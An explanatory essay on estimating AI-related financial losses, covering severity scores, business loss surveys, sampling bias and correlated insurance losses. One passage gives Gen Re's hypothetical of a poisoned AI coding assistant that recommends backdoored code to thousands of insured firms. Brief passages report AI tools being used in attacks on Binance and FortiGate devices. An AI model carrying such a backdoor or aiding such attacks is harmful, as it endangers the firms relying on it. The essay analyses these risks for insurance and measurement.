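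Pooling works only if the limit is low enough. Pal and colleagues prove that capping extremely heavy-tailed losses doesn't by itself make it worthwhile to spread them, and the example helps explain why. With a tail index of 0.9 and a limit of $2 million, the average of about 3,500 claims has a standard error of 5%. With a limit of $20 billion, the same precision would take about 5.5 million claims. Both figures assume that claims are independent, which is false if a shared cause produces many of them at once.

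A limit makes the insurer's costs predictable, but the firm, its creditors, its customers or the public still bears the rest of the loss. The part above $2 million is 16% of the expected total with an index of 1.3, and more than half with an index of 1.1. An estimate of the harm to society has to include that part, which depends almost entirely on an index that can't be estimated precisely from the data.

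Insurance claims may not help much in estimating the largest losses. If a policy has a $2 million limit and the insurer records only what it paid, a loss of $3 million and one of $3 billion both appear in its files as $2 million. An analyst studying the tail needs the full loss.

### AI losses with known sums

AI has no equivalent of the Advisen data, but some events have a published sum. The smallest in the table below is the C$812 (about US$600) that a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay in 2024 to Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The next two are the smallest and largest sums among the deepfake and voice-cloning frauds that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. The Taiwanese romance scam ring allegedly used voice-changing software.

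The two largest sums are far larger than the others. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in a theft that involved an internal AI tool, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*.

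| Event | Sum | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot award | $600 | Below 0.001% |
| Smallest fraud in the summer 2026 batch | $2,000 | Below 0.001% |
| Largest fraud in the same batch | Nearly $1 million | 0.01% |
| Taiwanese romance scam ring | $28 million | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | 19% |
| Binance theft | $6.3 billion | 80% |

Removing the Binance theft reduces the total from $7.8 billion to about $1.5 billion, 98% of which is the Anthropic settlement. Removing the settlement too leaves $29 million, nearly all of it from the Taiwanese ring.

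These six events are illustrations, not a random sample, and large losses are more likely to make the news, so the list can't support an estimate of a tail index. The sums also measure different things. A settlement is what one side agreed to pay, which may be more or less than the harm to the other. The Taiwanese ring could count as one loss of $28 million or as more than 20,000 losses averaging about $1,400, and the second choice would make the tail look much lighter. The list leaves out the FBI's figure for investment frauds that mentioned AI because that figure is the sum of thousands of separate complaints.

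### How one theft can decide the total

The Binance theft dominates the list, but it is unclear how much of the loss to attribute to AI, because the attackers used AI tools alongside much older methods. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the exchange said the attackers reached its wallet engineers' devices with the help of a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools.

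The full $6.3 billion loss would be a poor measure of the harm that AI causes, even though an AI system played a part in it. If the whole loss were attributed to AI for that reason, it would also have to be attributed to fake job interviews, and adding up the losses attributed to each cause would give several times the amount stolen.

Another option is to ask what would have happened without the AI tools. Editors at the AI Incident Database use a similar test to decide whether to include an event. The loss attributed to AI is zero if the attackers would probably have got in anyway, and the full amount if the tools were essential. The public account of the attack doesn't establish whether the attackers needed the tools, and most of it comes from Binance, which has reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

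A third approach is to estimate how much the AI tools improved the attackers' chances. Suppose they had a 60% chance of success with the tools and would have had 40% without them. The tools then account for a third of the chance of success, so the analyst could attribute a third of the loss, $2.1 billion, to AI. This is the most sensible method in principle, but nobody knows the two probabilities.

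The size of the loss is uncertain too. Binance's chief executive, Yi He, estimated that roughly $3 billion of the assets had been frozen, according to Slashdot's *Binance Suffers Biggest Crypto Hack In History With $6.3 Billion Affected* (2026). If the exchange recovers all of that, the net loss is about $3.3 billion. EconoTimes reports that Binance also said 98% of the affected token assets had been replenished by 31 October. Replenishing customers' holdings moves the loss from the customers to whoever supplied the replacements, but doesn't recover the stolen coins.

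These choices change the total for all six events as follows:

| Share of the theft attributed to AI | Using the $6.3 billion taken | Using $3.3 billion after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $7.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| One third | $3.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| None | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The second-largest loss is also hard to classify. The judge in the Anthropic case had ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement could therefore count as a cost of AI development or as an ordinary piracy case. If an analyst leaves out both events, the total is $29 million, about 1/270 of the highest figure. In a year with one such event, a published total for AI losses depends mostly on how its compilers classified that event.

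### Severity scores and their errors

The financial loss from most AI incidents is unknown, and many involve harms that are hard to measure in money. The MIT AI Risk Initiative therefore rates the severity of each incident in its tracker from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), with a separate score for each type of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to privacy.

Mylius (2025), who built the tool, explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that its language model first summarises the news reports and lists the harms. In a separate step, it rates each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.

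The research group MIT FutureTech used a scale based on Mylius's work in a survey of experts and published its definitions. Two of its ten categories show how wide the levels are:

| Level | Direct financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below $10,000 | None, or minor injuries |
| 2 | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3 | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 deaths |
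| 4 | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
| 5 | $100 billion or more | More than 1 million deaths |

Levels 2 to 4 each span a factor of 100 in monetary loss, so an error of one point can change the loss estimate by a factor of 100, and an error of two points by a factor of 10,000. The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion.

Mylius's 2025 spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give. Ratings differed more often for harms that are hard to quantify, and a few differed by much more than two points.

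Scoring errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when an analyst converts the scores into money. Suppose 100 incidents each cost $100,000, for a total of $10 million, and each should score 2. The tool rates ten of them one point too high and ten one point too low. The analyst assigns a typical value to each level: $5,000 for level 1, $100,000 for level 2 and $10 million for level 3. The ten overrated incidents add $99 million to the total, while the ten underrated ones remove less than $1 million. The resulting estimate is about $108 million, nearly eleven times the true total.

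There is particular reason to doubt the highest scores. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, examined the scores of 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a score of 1 and ten had a score of 5. If level 5 meant the same as in the expert survey, those ten would have cost at least $1 trillion in total. This can't be right, since even the Binance theft would only reach level 4. Either the threshold for level 5 is lower in the tracker or the tool's scores for these incidents are too high, so anyone using the scores would need to read all ten by hand.

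The tool may have improved since Mylius's spot checks. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared eight language models' labels with labels that human raters had agreed on. It now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. But two experts can disagree a good deal when a news report leaves out details.

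One of the team's two measures of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, is also a poor guide to errors measured in money. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size in points, so confusing levels 1 and 2 counts the same as confusing levels 3 and 4, although the amounts at stake could be 10,000 times larger in the second case.

### Why the scores cannot be added

Severity scores are ordinal, which means they rank harms from less to more severe but don't measure the differences between them. Suppose four incidents in one year each have a financial score of 2, and four incidents the next year have scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1. The scores total 8 in the first year and 7 in the second, so the first year looks worse. But if a typical level 2 loss is $100,000 and a typical level 4 loss is $1 billion, the first year cost $400,000 and the second more than $1 billion.

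Adding scores for different kinds of harm is even harder to justify. On the survey's scale, a loss of $2 million, the death of one person, the deaths of 99 people and widespread discrimination all score 3. Nobody has shown that these are equally bad, and Mylius explicitly claims no equivalence between categories. Three incidents with negligible harm would add up to the same score as a death. To combine such harms, an analyst would have to decide how much money, or how much discrimination, is as bad as a death. People disagree about that for moral reasons, so better incident data wouldn't settle it.

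A single score for the whole incident hides the same judgement. An older classification in the AI Incident Database gave each incident one severity label, whatever the type of harm, so "moderate" could mean that people were injured or that an event materially affected someone's finances or civil liberties. It also labelled near misses the same way as actual harm.

Giudici and colleagues tried to rank types of harm without treating the scores as quantities. One of their measures rises as more incidents have high scores, and for direct harm it ranks malicious content first and environmental damage last. Two other measures rise as incidents are spread more unevenly across the five levels, and they rank environmental damage first and malicious content last, because almost every incident has the lowest possible score for environmental damage. The researchers warn that a high value on these two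 measures doesn't indicate greater severity, but suggest it could help identify priorities. With this data, that would direct attention to environmental damage, which has the fewest serious cases.

Simple counts are safer because they don't depend on the distance between levels, and a reader can check the incidents behind them. An analyst can report how many incidents reached at least level 3 for physical harm, and separately how many did so for financial loss. But an analyst can't calculate the mean severity, which an expected loss requires, from these counts.

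## Judging surveys of AI losses

Researchers can't calculate a mean loss from severity scores, but surveys of businesses report one in dollars. In 2025, the consultancies EY and Infosys each asked executives at large companies what AI had cost them. EY's mean was $4.4 million per company, and Infosys's was about $800,000. Cybercrime surveys have produced such estimates for much longer, and their critics have identified how they go wrong.

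### Where survey errors come from

In 2011, two Microsoft researchers examined the surveys behind most published estimates of cybercrime losses. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, divide the error in a survey's mean into three parts. Sampling error arises when the people contacted differ from the whole population. Non-response error arises when those who answer differ from those who don't. Response error is the gap between what respondents really lost and what they report. The parts add up:

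population mean − reported mean = (population mean − mean of those contacted) + (mean of those contacted − true mean of those who answer) + (true mean of those who answer − reported mean)

In an election poll every answer counts the same, so the main difficulty is finding a representative sample. Losses are harder to estimate because a few victims account for much of the total. Florêncio and Herley compare this to wealth in the United States, where the richest 1% of households hold about a third of the total. Even a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 households would include only ten of these, and that third would have to be estimated from their answers.

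Errors in reported sums of money tend to push a survey's estimate up. Someone who lost $1,000 can understate the loss by $1,000 at most but can overstate it by any amount, so many underestimates may not offset one large overestimate. Surveys of sexual behaviour offer a rare check on this kind of error, because in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two sexes' average numbers of opposite-sex partners must match. In these surveys, men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners. Most of the gap comes from a small share of men who report very large numbers, and it almost disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners.

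Similar errors have distorted official financial estimates. In a 1983 survey of American household finances, one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion, or about 10%, to the estimate of national wealth. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, surveyed 4,917 people and estimated that identity theft had cost $15.6 billion. It had discarded two answers, apparently including a claim of $999,999 for "theft of intellectual property". Those two answers would have added $37.3 billion, raising the estimate to about $53 billion. The agency's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so keeping the two answers would have removed the dip in 2006, which Florêncio and Herley regard as a likely sign of noise.

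Florêncio and Herley overstate the problem when they write that the bias is always upward. Victims forget some losses and never discover others, which pushes estimates down. If everyone answers honestly, the mean is also more likely to be too low than too high, because samples from a heavy-tailed distribution usually miss the largest losses. When one huge answer does raise the mean, an analyst can't tell whether the loss is real without verifying the answer.

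### When few respondents are victims

Non-response does most damage when the event is rare. Florêncio and Herley give an approximation:

estimated rate = true rate × (victims' response rate / non-victims' response rate)

Suppose 2% of firms have had an incident, and researchers contact 10,000 firms. Half of the 200 victims answer because the subject matters to them, but only 10% of the other 9,800 do. Victims are therefore five times as likely to answer, and the formula gives an estimated rate of 2% × 5 = 10%. The exact figure is 100 victims among 1,080 answers, or 9.3%. Florêncio and Herley suspect this kind of bias in a 2007 survey by the research company Gartner, which put the share of people who fall for phishing at ten times the level that other methods suggested.

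The formula doesn't work for common events, but an exact version does. It multiplies the odds, meaning the number of victims for each non-victim, by the ratio of response rates.

Rare events also shrink the useful sample. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, the estimate of the mean loss rests on 20 people, and each of them is 5% of that group. For a Pareto distribution, the share of the total that belongs to the top fraction P of victims is

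share = P^((a − 1) / a)

where a is the tail index. Florêncio and Herley put the exponent for American wealth at 2.32, but theirs describes how common each size is, not how many cases exceed it, and is therefore one higher than the tail index. With a = 1.32, the top 5% account for 0.05^(0.32/1.32), or 48% of the total. One person can thus be expected to supply about half of the estimate. With an index of 1.1, which is plausible for cyber losses, that person's share would be 76%.

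Scaling up to a national total magnifies this person's answer. When 1,000 respondents represent a population of 200 million, each stands for 200,000 people. A single claim of $50,000 therefore adds

$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

to the national estimate, and a claim of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion. Some claims will also be inventions. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the reported losses could be fictional, and a larger sample would contain the same proportion.

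Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should trust the cybercrime surveys of their day at all. Their case is very strong for means and totals but weaker for simple percentages, because a respondent can't exaggerate a yes or no a thousandfold. One false "yes" among 1,000 answers moves the percentage by a tenth of a point.

### Two surveys of AI losses

EY published its survey results in *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* and described its method in a press release, *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025). The other survey is Infosys' *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025).

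| | EY | Infosys |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 975 executives in 21 countries | About 1,500 executives in 7 countries |
| Companies' yearly revenue | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
| Fieldwork | Between July and September 2025 | March and April 2025 |
| Headline share | 99% had financial losses | 95% had at least one incident |
| Share that lost over $1 million | 64% | 26% |
| Mean loss | $4.4 million | About $800,000 |
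| Period | Not stated | Two years |
| Published total | $4.3 billion for the sample | $1.4 billion to $2.9 billion a year worldwide |

EY's total for 975 companies is therefore larger than Infosys's yearly total for all the businesses in the world.

Part of the explanation is how Infosys extrapolated. It estimated that its sample lost $750 million to $1.5 billion over two years, or half that per year. Its world total is only about 3.8 times the yearly figure, which implies about 5,700 companies worldwide like those in the sample. Infosys calls this the cost "globally across all businesses", but the UK alone has 1.4 million businesses with employees. The figure can only be a total for very large companies, unless smaller ones lose nothing. Applying EY's mean to the same 5,700 companies would give about $25 billion.

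The extrapolation can't explain why the means differ by a factor of 5.5. Firm size probably explains little, because both surveys set the same minimum revenue, though EY's companies could have been larger on average. The period covered could matter, since EY doesn't specify one and its respondents may have counted all losses since their company first used AI. But at the yearly rate Infosys found, a company would take 11 years to lose $4.4 million.

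EY and Infosys defined losses very differently. EY asked about losses from AI-related risks, and the most common were non-compliance with AI regulations (57% of companies), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). An executive would probably struggle to put a dollar figure on a missed sustainability goal. Infosys counted only direct losses, such as lost revenue or increased costs from an AI error. It left out fines, legal costs, reputational damage and the cost of data breaches, although 46% of the companies that answered its question on damage reported legal damage and 53% reported reputational damage. This difference in scope probably accounts for much of the gap, but neither company published the breakdown that would show how much.

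The answer bands may explain some of the rest. Infosys's highest band was "more than $2 million", which 8% of companies chose. Its range for the sample's total loss matches what you get by placing every company at the bottom of its band and then at the top, if the highest band ends at about $3 million. EY refers to companies that lost over $10 million. A company that lost $1.1 billion would fall in the same Infosys band as one that lost $2.1 million, yet its loss alone would double the sample's total. The Infosys mean is therefore closer to a limited expected loss, which caps each loss before averaging, than to a true mean.

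The bands also place the median loss in the Infosys survey between $500,000 and $1 million, so the mean is less than twice the median. In the Advisen data on cyber losses, the mean was about 100 times the median. A survey that can't record a loss above $3 million would show a much smaller gap even if AI losses varied as widely as cyber losses, though AI losses at large companies may in fact vary less.

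How respondents were recruited is another possible cause. EY used an anonymous online survey of executives with some responsibility for AI, and Infosys surveyed executives involved in governing or running it. Neither company reports a response rate. Companies with losses may have been more willing to respond, but this is unlikely to explain EY's 99%. That share means 99 companies with losses for each one without. If companies with losses were five times as likely to respond, the true ratio would be about 20 to one, and 95% of companies would still have had losses. A very broad definition of loss is a more likely reason for such a high share.

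Some of the answers in the Infosys survey are hard to reconcile. On a scale of damage from one to seven, 13% of the 1,418 respondents to that question chose seven, which meant a threat to the company's existence. That is about 180 companies with revenues above $1 billion. Yet only 8% of the full sample reported direct losses above $2 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company of that size. Damage to reputation might explain a few of these cases, but executives probably used "threatening existence" loosely.

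Both sponsors sell services that large AI losses would make more attractive. EY offers consulting and a set of products called EY.ai for Risk, and Infosys sells a system for monitoring and protecting companies' AI projects. This is a good reason to examine claims that companies with better controls lose less. It doesn't prove that the numbers are biased, and Infosys itself calls the financial losses relatively small.

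### Why 25 leaders cannot show that controls work

Infosys scored each company on its "responsible AI" practices, such as testing models for bias and planning how to respond to incidents. It reports that the 25 "leaders" that met all its standards had 39% lower financial losses. The 39% refers to the cost of incidents per AI initiative, which was $10,700 for leaders and $17,600 for the other companies, excluding nine "laggards".

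With so few leaders, one company could change the result. If Infosys took a simple average across companies, a single leader with a cost of $183,000 per initiative rather than the average would erase the difference.

The larger groups show no benefit from controls. About 225 "followers" met roughly three quarters of the standards, but their cost per initiative was $17,600, the same as for the around 1,200 "beginners", who met only some. It seems likely that the 25 leaders differ from the rest by chance or for some reason other than their controls. The alternative is that controls help only when a company has every one of them, which would be surprising.

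The cost per initiative could be lower because leaders run more small projects, where less is at stake. Companies that have had few expensive failures might also find good practice easier to afford. And the same executive described both the controls and the losses, so an executive who wanted to make the company look good could have overstated the controls and understated the losses.

Infosys applies this reasoning to an unwelcome result. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys explains that larger teams oversee more projects and detect more incidents, and are not directly to blame for the losses. This is sensible, but the 39% figure needs the same caution. Infosys acknowledges in an appendix that its correlations have several possible explanations.

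EY's evidence has similar weaknesses. Companies that had lost over $10 million had an average of 4.5 out of ten suitable controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. The controls may have prevented losses, but companies that use AI more heavily could also have larger losses and more trouble keeping their controls up to date.

### What IBM's average leaves out

IBM's yearly study of data breaches, the source of one of the most widely quoted figures for cyber losses, now includes a figure for AI. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the average breach cost $4.99 million, while breaches in which the attackers used AI cost an average of $6 million. Most of these AI-enabled breaches involved deepfake impersonation or malware that used AI.

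The average excludes the largest breaches. The 2026 study covered 602 organisations and breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records. Its method is much the same as that of the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which the Ponemon Institute researched for IBM. That report warns against applying its cost per record to breaches of millions of records.

Leaving out the largest losses is different from capping them, as an insurance limit does. Suppose nine breaches cost $2 million each and a tenth costs $500 million. The mean loss is $51.8 million. Capping each loss at $20 million lowers this to $3.8 million, while leaving out the tenth breach lowers it to $2 million. An insurer that used the $2 million figure to price a policy with a $20 million limit would undercharge.

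IBM excludes breaches based on the number of records involved, not their cost. Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two, so the sample may still include some very expensive breaches, while the rule removes some cheap ones. The rule also removes very small breaches, which raises the average. The $4.99 million average therefore describes medium-sized breaches at the organisations that took part, and is not the cost of a typical breach or the mean for all breaches.

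The 2025 report is unusually open about its other limits. The researchers say nobody can calculate margins of error from the results, because they chose organisations by judgement instead of at random. They didn't test for non-response bias, and believe the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security. Respondents marked their costs on a number line instead of giving exact sums, which protected confidentiality but made the answers less precise.

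The AI figure has the same limits. AI-enabled breaches may cost about $1 million more than the overall average because attackers who use AI choose richer targets, and without a margin of error, readers can't tell whether chance could explain the gap. The $6 million is also the whole cost of those breaches, much of which would probably have occurred without AI. The number is also easy to misread. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* gave $6 million as the new average for all breaches and $4.99 million as the average a year earlier.

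### What surveys can measure well

Despite these faults, surveys reach events that no journalist or regulator hears about. The UK government's yearly survey provides good evidence of how many there are. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 40% of the businesses that had identified a breach or attack said they had reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation. A database that relies on public reports would miss those incidents at the other 60%.

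Surveys also reach companies that had no incident, so researchers can count victims and firms at risk in the same sample and calculate a rate. DSIT found that 31% of UK businesses, or about 440,000, were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. This figure includes businesses only considering AI, so it is an upper limit on the number of users. With separate answers for each group, researchers could count the firms exposed to AI losses.

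### How an official random-sample survey works

DSIT and the Home Office commission the survey from the research company Ipsos, which drew a random sample from a commercial database of businesses. Between August and December 2025, Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses, nearly all by telephone. Interviewers called each business at least seven times, stopping earlier only if they got an interview or a refusal, or could judge whether the business was eligible. This makes it harder for the companies most interested in the subject to dominate the results.

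Ipsos deliberately interviewed more large companies than a simple random sample would contain, then gave each of them less weight. Businesses with 250 or more employees made up 7% of the interviews but only about 1% of the weighted results. Each business with fewer than ten employees represents roughly 1,000 others, and each large one roughly 100. A £1 million loss therefore adds about £100 million to a national total if a large company reports it, and about £1 billion if a small one does. Florêncio and Herley recommend this approach for unevenly distributed sums. They cite an American survey of household finances that added 438 households from its wealthiest groups to a general sample of 3,824.

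The researchers also check the largest answers, and this can correct errors in both directions. In the latest edition they flagged five answers and listened to the interview recordings. They changed one company's answer on the number of attacks to "don't know" because they couldn't confirm it. They raised several answers from a large business that had suffered an extremely expensive attack because the questionnaire had capped them too low.

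When respondents could give only a range for the cost of their worst breach, the researchers used the mean of the exact answers within that range instead of its midpoint. Costs tend to cluster near the bottom of each range. For example, if the exact answers between £100 and £500 average £200, the midpoint of £300 would overstate the cost by half.

Even with these precautions, DSIT has stopped publishing mean costs, because a few large losses make them unreliable and could identify the companies concerned. In the previous edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), the mean cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £1,600. The new edition reports a median of £0, with three quarters of the costs at £200 or less and 5% at £4,000 or more. DSIT also says that its cost figures, which come from a random sample, are unsuitable for estimating a national total. Infosys made a much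 bolder claim when it calculated a world total from a sample with no stated selection method.

Percentages are more reliable. DSIT estimates that 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the past year, and the margin of error for a result near 50% is 2.6 percentage points. In its *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation judged the survey clear and insightful but asked DSIT to state such margins more plainly.

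However, the margin covers only chance, and the response rate was only 7%, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible contacts. The adjusted rate before the pandemic was 27%. If victims were twice as likely to respond as other businesses, the true rate of victimization would be about 27%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 60%. DSIT notes that low response rates often cause little bias, but it suspects that businesses with serious incidents may be less willing to take part. Breaches that nobody noticed would raise the true rate further.

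A survey of AI losses could use the same design. Researchers would ask a random sample of businesses whether they use AI, then whether they had experienced a precisely defined event, such as an AI agent deleting business data, in the past 12 months and how much it had cost them. They would interview additional large companies and ask those reporting the largest losses for invoices or accounts.

Such a survey would estimate frequency much better than severity. If 1% of businesses had experienced the event, a survey the size of DSIT's would put the rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.5%, ignoring non-response bias. But it would find only about 20 victims, too few to estimate the mean loss reliably. It would also miss harm to people outside the businesses surveyed.

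### Questions to ask of a survey figure

Florêncio and Herley would discard any loss estimate whose authors don't disclose the method, or don't give the median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. This is a good rule for means and totals, although a survey that fails it can still show what kinds of loss companies report. The other questions below help readers judge how much weight a figure deserves.

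| Question | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| How did researchers choose the respondents, and how many responded? | They chose volunteers or contacts, or give no response rate |
| How many respondents had a loss? | The mean rests on a few dozen answers or fewer |
| What counted as a loss, and over what period? | The definition includes things with no clear price, or there is no stated period |
| What is the median? | It is missing, or the mean is many times higher |
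| How did researchers treat the largest losses? | They excluded them, put them in an open-ended band or accepted them unchecked |
| How many people or companies does each respondent stand for? | That number times the largest answer makes up much of the total |
| Does the total cover companies unlike those in the sample? | Researchers surveyed only large companies but describe the result as a cost to all businesses |
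| Does the figure support a claim about what prevents losses? | The claim rests on a comparison of companies that chose their own controls, and the sponsor sells such controls |

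## Losses that strike many victims at once

A survey of randomly chosen businesses can show how many of them had an AI incident last year, but not whether last year was typical. If incidents have separate causes, the number changes little from year to year. But when many businesses depend on the same model, cloud service or software component, a single failure can harm all of them in the same week, which an average from earlier years would not predict.

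Insurers use the term accumulation for many losses that arise from one shared cause. The Geneva Association (2023) warns that a cyber event can harm many organisations around the world at once and lead to claims under several kinds of policy. Floods also cause many claims at once, but an insurer can limit its losses from any one flood by covering buildings on different rivers. Weber and colleagues point out that cyber risk has no comparable measure of distance. A firm in Oslo and a firm in Lima may rely on the same cloud provider, and their insurer may not learn of the connection until both file claims.

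### How dependence shrinks a sample

Classical insurance methods work well for losses that strike each firm independently, such as losses from internal errors. *Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* calls these idiosyncratic risks. Losses with a shared cause partly repeat one another, so each gives an analyst less new information than an independent loss would.

Suppose the yearly losses of n firms each have variance v, and every pair of firms has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is

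(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is zero, this is just v / n. Otherwise, the second bracket shows how much dependence inflates the variance. Dividing n by that bracket gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent firms that would produce an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 10,000 firms and a correlation of 0.01, this is 10,000 / 100.99, so the data carry the information of about 99 independent firms.

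Even a correlation of 0.01 between firms makes an estimate of incident frequency much less precise. If each firm has a 2% chance of an incident in a given year, this correlation means that when one firm has an incident, any other firm's chance is about 3%. One year of data from 10,000 independent firms would put the frequency between about 1.7% and 2.3%. With the correlation, those 10,000 firms are equivalent to only 99 independent ones, and the margin of error is almost three percentage points either way, which is more than the frequency itself. Adding firms barely helps, since even a million would be equivalent to only 100 independent ones. Adding years helps more, as long as each year's shared causes are unrelated to those of the year before.

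### A catastrophe that ordinary claims don't reveal

In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re used an invented portfolio to show what an insurer can and can't learn from its claims. The imagined insurer has 10,000 cyber policies with an average premium of $15,000, so it collects $150 million a year. Each policy pays at most $2 million. About 2% of policyholders have a contained incident each year, such as ransomware on a single network, at an average cost of $250,000. The insurer can expect about 200 such claims a year, costing $50 million.

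Gen Re then supposes that 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and that someone has poisoned its model so that it recommends code with a backdoor. If attackers used every backdoor at once, the insurer could owe up to $8 billion.

A much smaller event would ruin the estimate. If one shared failure caused full-limit losses at 5% of policyholders, the insurer would owe 500 × $2 million = $1 billion, equal to 20 years of ordinary claims or nearly seven years of premiums.

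The insurer can't use ordinary claims to estimate the probability of this shared event. After ten years without the event, it would have about 2,000 claims and could estimate the frequency of contained incidents to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But it would have only ten yearly observations for the shared event, all of them zero. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of ten years without the event is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. At 95% confidence, the yearly probability could therefore still be as high as about 26%.

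| Yearly probability of the shared event | Its expected yearly cost | All expected claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $50 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $60 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $100 million |
| 26% | $260 million | $310 million |

The same ten years of claims are consistent with every row. In the first row, premiums are three times the expected claims, and in the last they cover less than half of the expected claims.

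Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 298 years without the event. Thirty insurers that pooled ten years of data each would still have observed only ten years, because a failure of the coding assistant would hit all their customers in the same year.

A low correlation between firms doesn't rule out a catastrophic year either. If the shared event has a 1% yearly probability and hits 5% of firms at random, the correlation between any two firms' incidents is only about 0.001, a tenth of the figure in the earlier example. Effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't measure the risk of such a year.

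Selling more policies may not help either. Pal and colleagues show that their warning against pooling extremely heavy-tailed losses also holds when the worst losses tend to happen together.

### What firms can have in common

Firms can suffer losses together when a service they share stops working, a product they share has a defect, or attackers exploit a weakness they have in common. This can also happen when firms use different AI models that make similar mistakes.

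The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025 is an example of a shared service failing. According to Actuarial Review, it began when two automated systems tried to update the same data at the same time. It lasted up to 12 hours, and CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, estimated that it affected more than 70,000 organisations. Nine days later, a mistaken configuration change disrupted a Microsoft cloud service.

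AI models can also become unavailable for political reasons. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal. It returned on 1 July with new safeguards. Any product that relied on Fable 5 alone would have stopped working for weeks, however reliable the data centres were.

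The best-known example of a shared defect is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers' computers in July 2024. The closest AI equivalent would be a flawed model version that many firms rely on. Such a flaw might be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because the model would keep producing plausible answers. No large loss of this kind has been recorded so far, and Gen Re notes that a foundation model on which many systems depend has not yet failed at scale.

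In 2025, attackers exploited a shared vulnerability in Microsoft's SharePoint software. S&P Global (2025) also describes ransomware attacks on suppliers, including one on MUSE, a system that Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports shared. To a customer, an attack like this looks much like an outage.

AI can help attackers exploit a common weakness at more firms. Laux and colleagues report that in January and February 2026 an unsophisticated attacker used AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker didn't need a flaw in the devices, because their owners had weak passwords and no second login step. One attacker was therefore able to breach many firms without a failure at a shared supplier.

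Early research on cyber insurance offers a way to sort such cases. Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguished correlation between the computers within one firm from correlation between firms. An insider attack may damage many of a firm's systems but usually does not affect other firms, so correlation is high within the firm and low between firms. Correlation within a firm affects the firm's demand for insurance, while correlation between firms affects the price the insurer has to charge. Böhme and Kataria also used records from decoy computers to estimate how strongly attacks on different networks coincide.

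An AI mistake can cause a large loss at one company or losses at many companies at once. If a company gives one agent access to all its databases, a single mistake could damage every department but leave other companies unharmed. If the mistake comes from a new version of the underlying model, other companies' agents that use that version may make it too. Estimating the first kind of loss requires better data on how severe a loss at one company can be, and the second requires better data on how many companies use the same version.

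### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a second company's model protects a firm if the first becomes unavailable, but offers less protection against errors if both models tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the second, which covered 349 models and had more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

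Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An insurer would have been badly mistaken to treat these two as independent suppliers.

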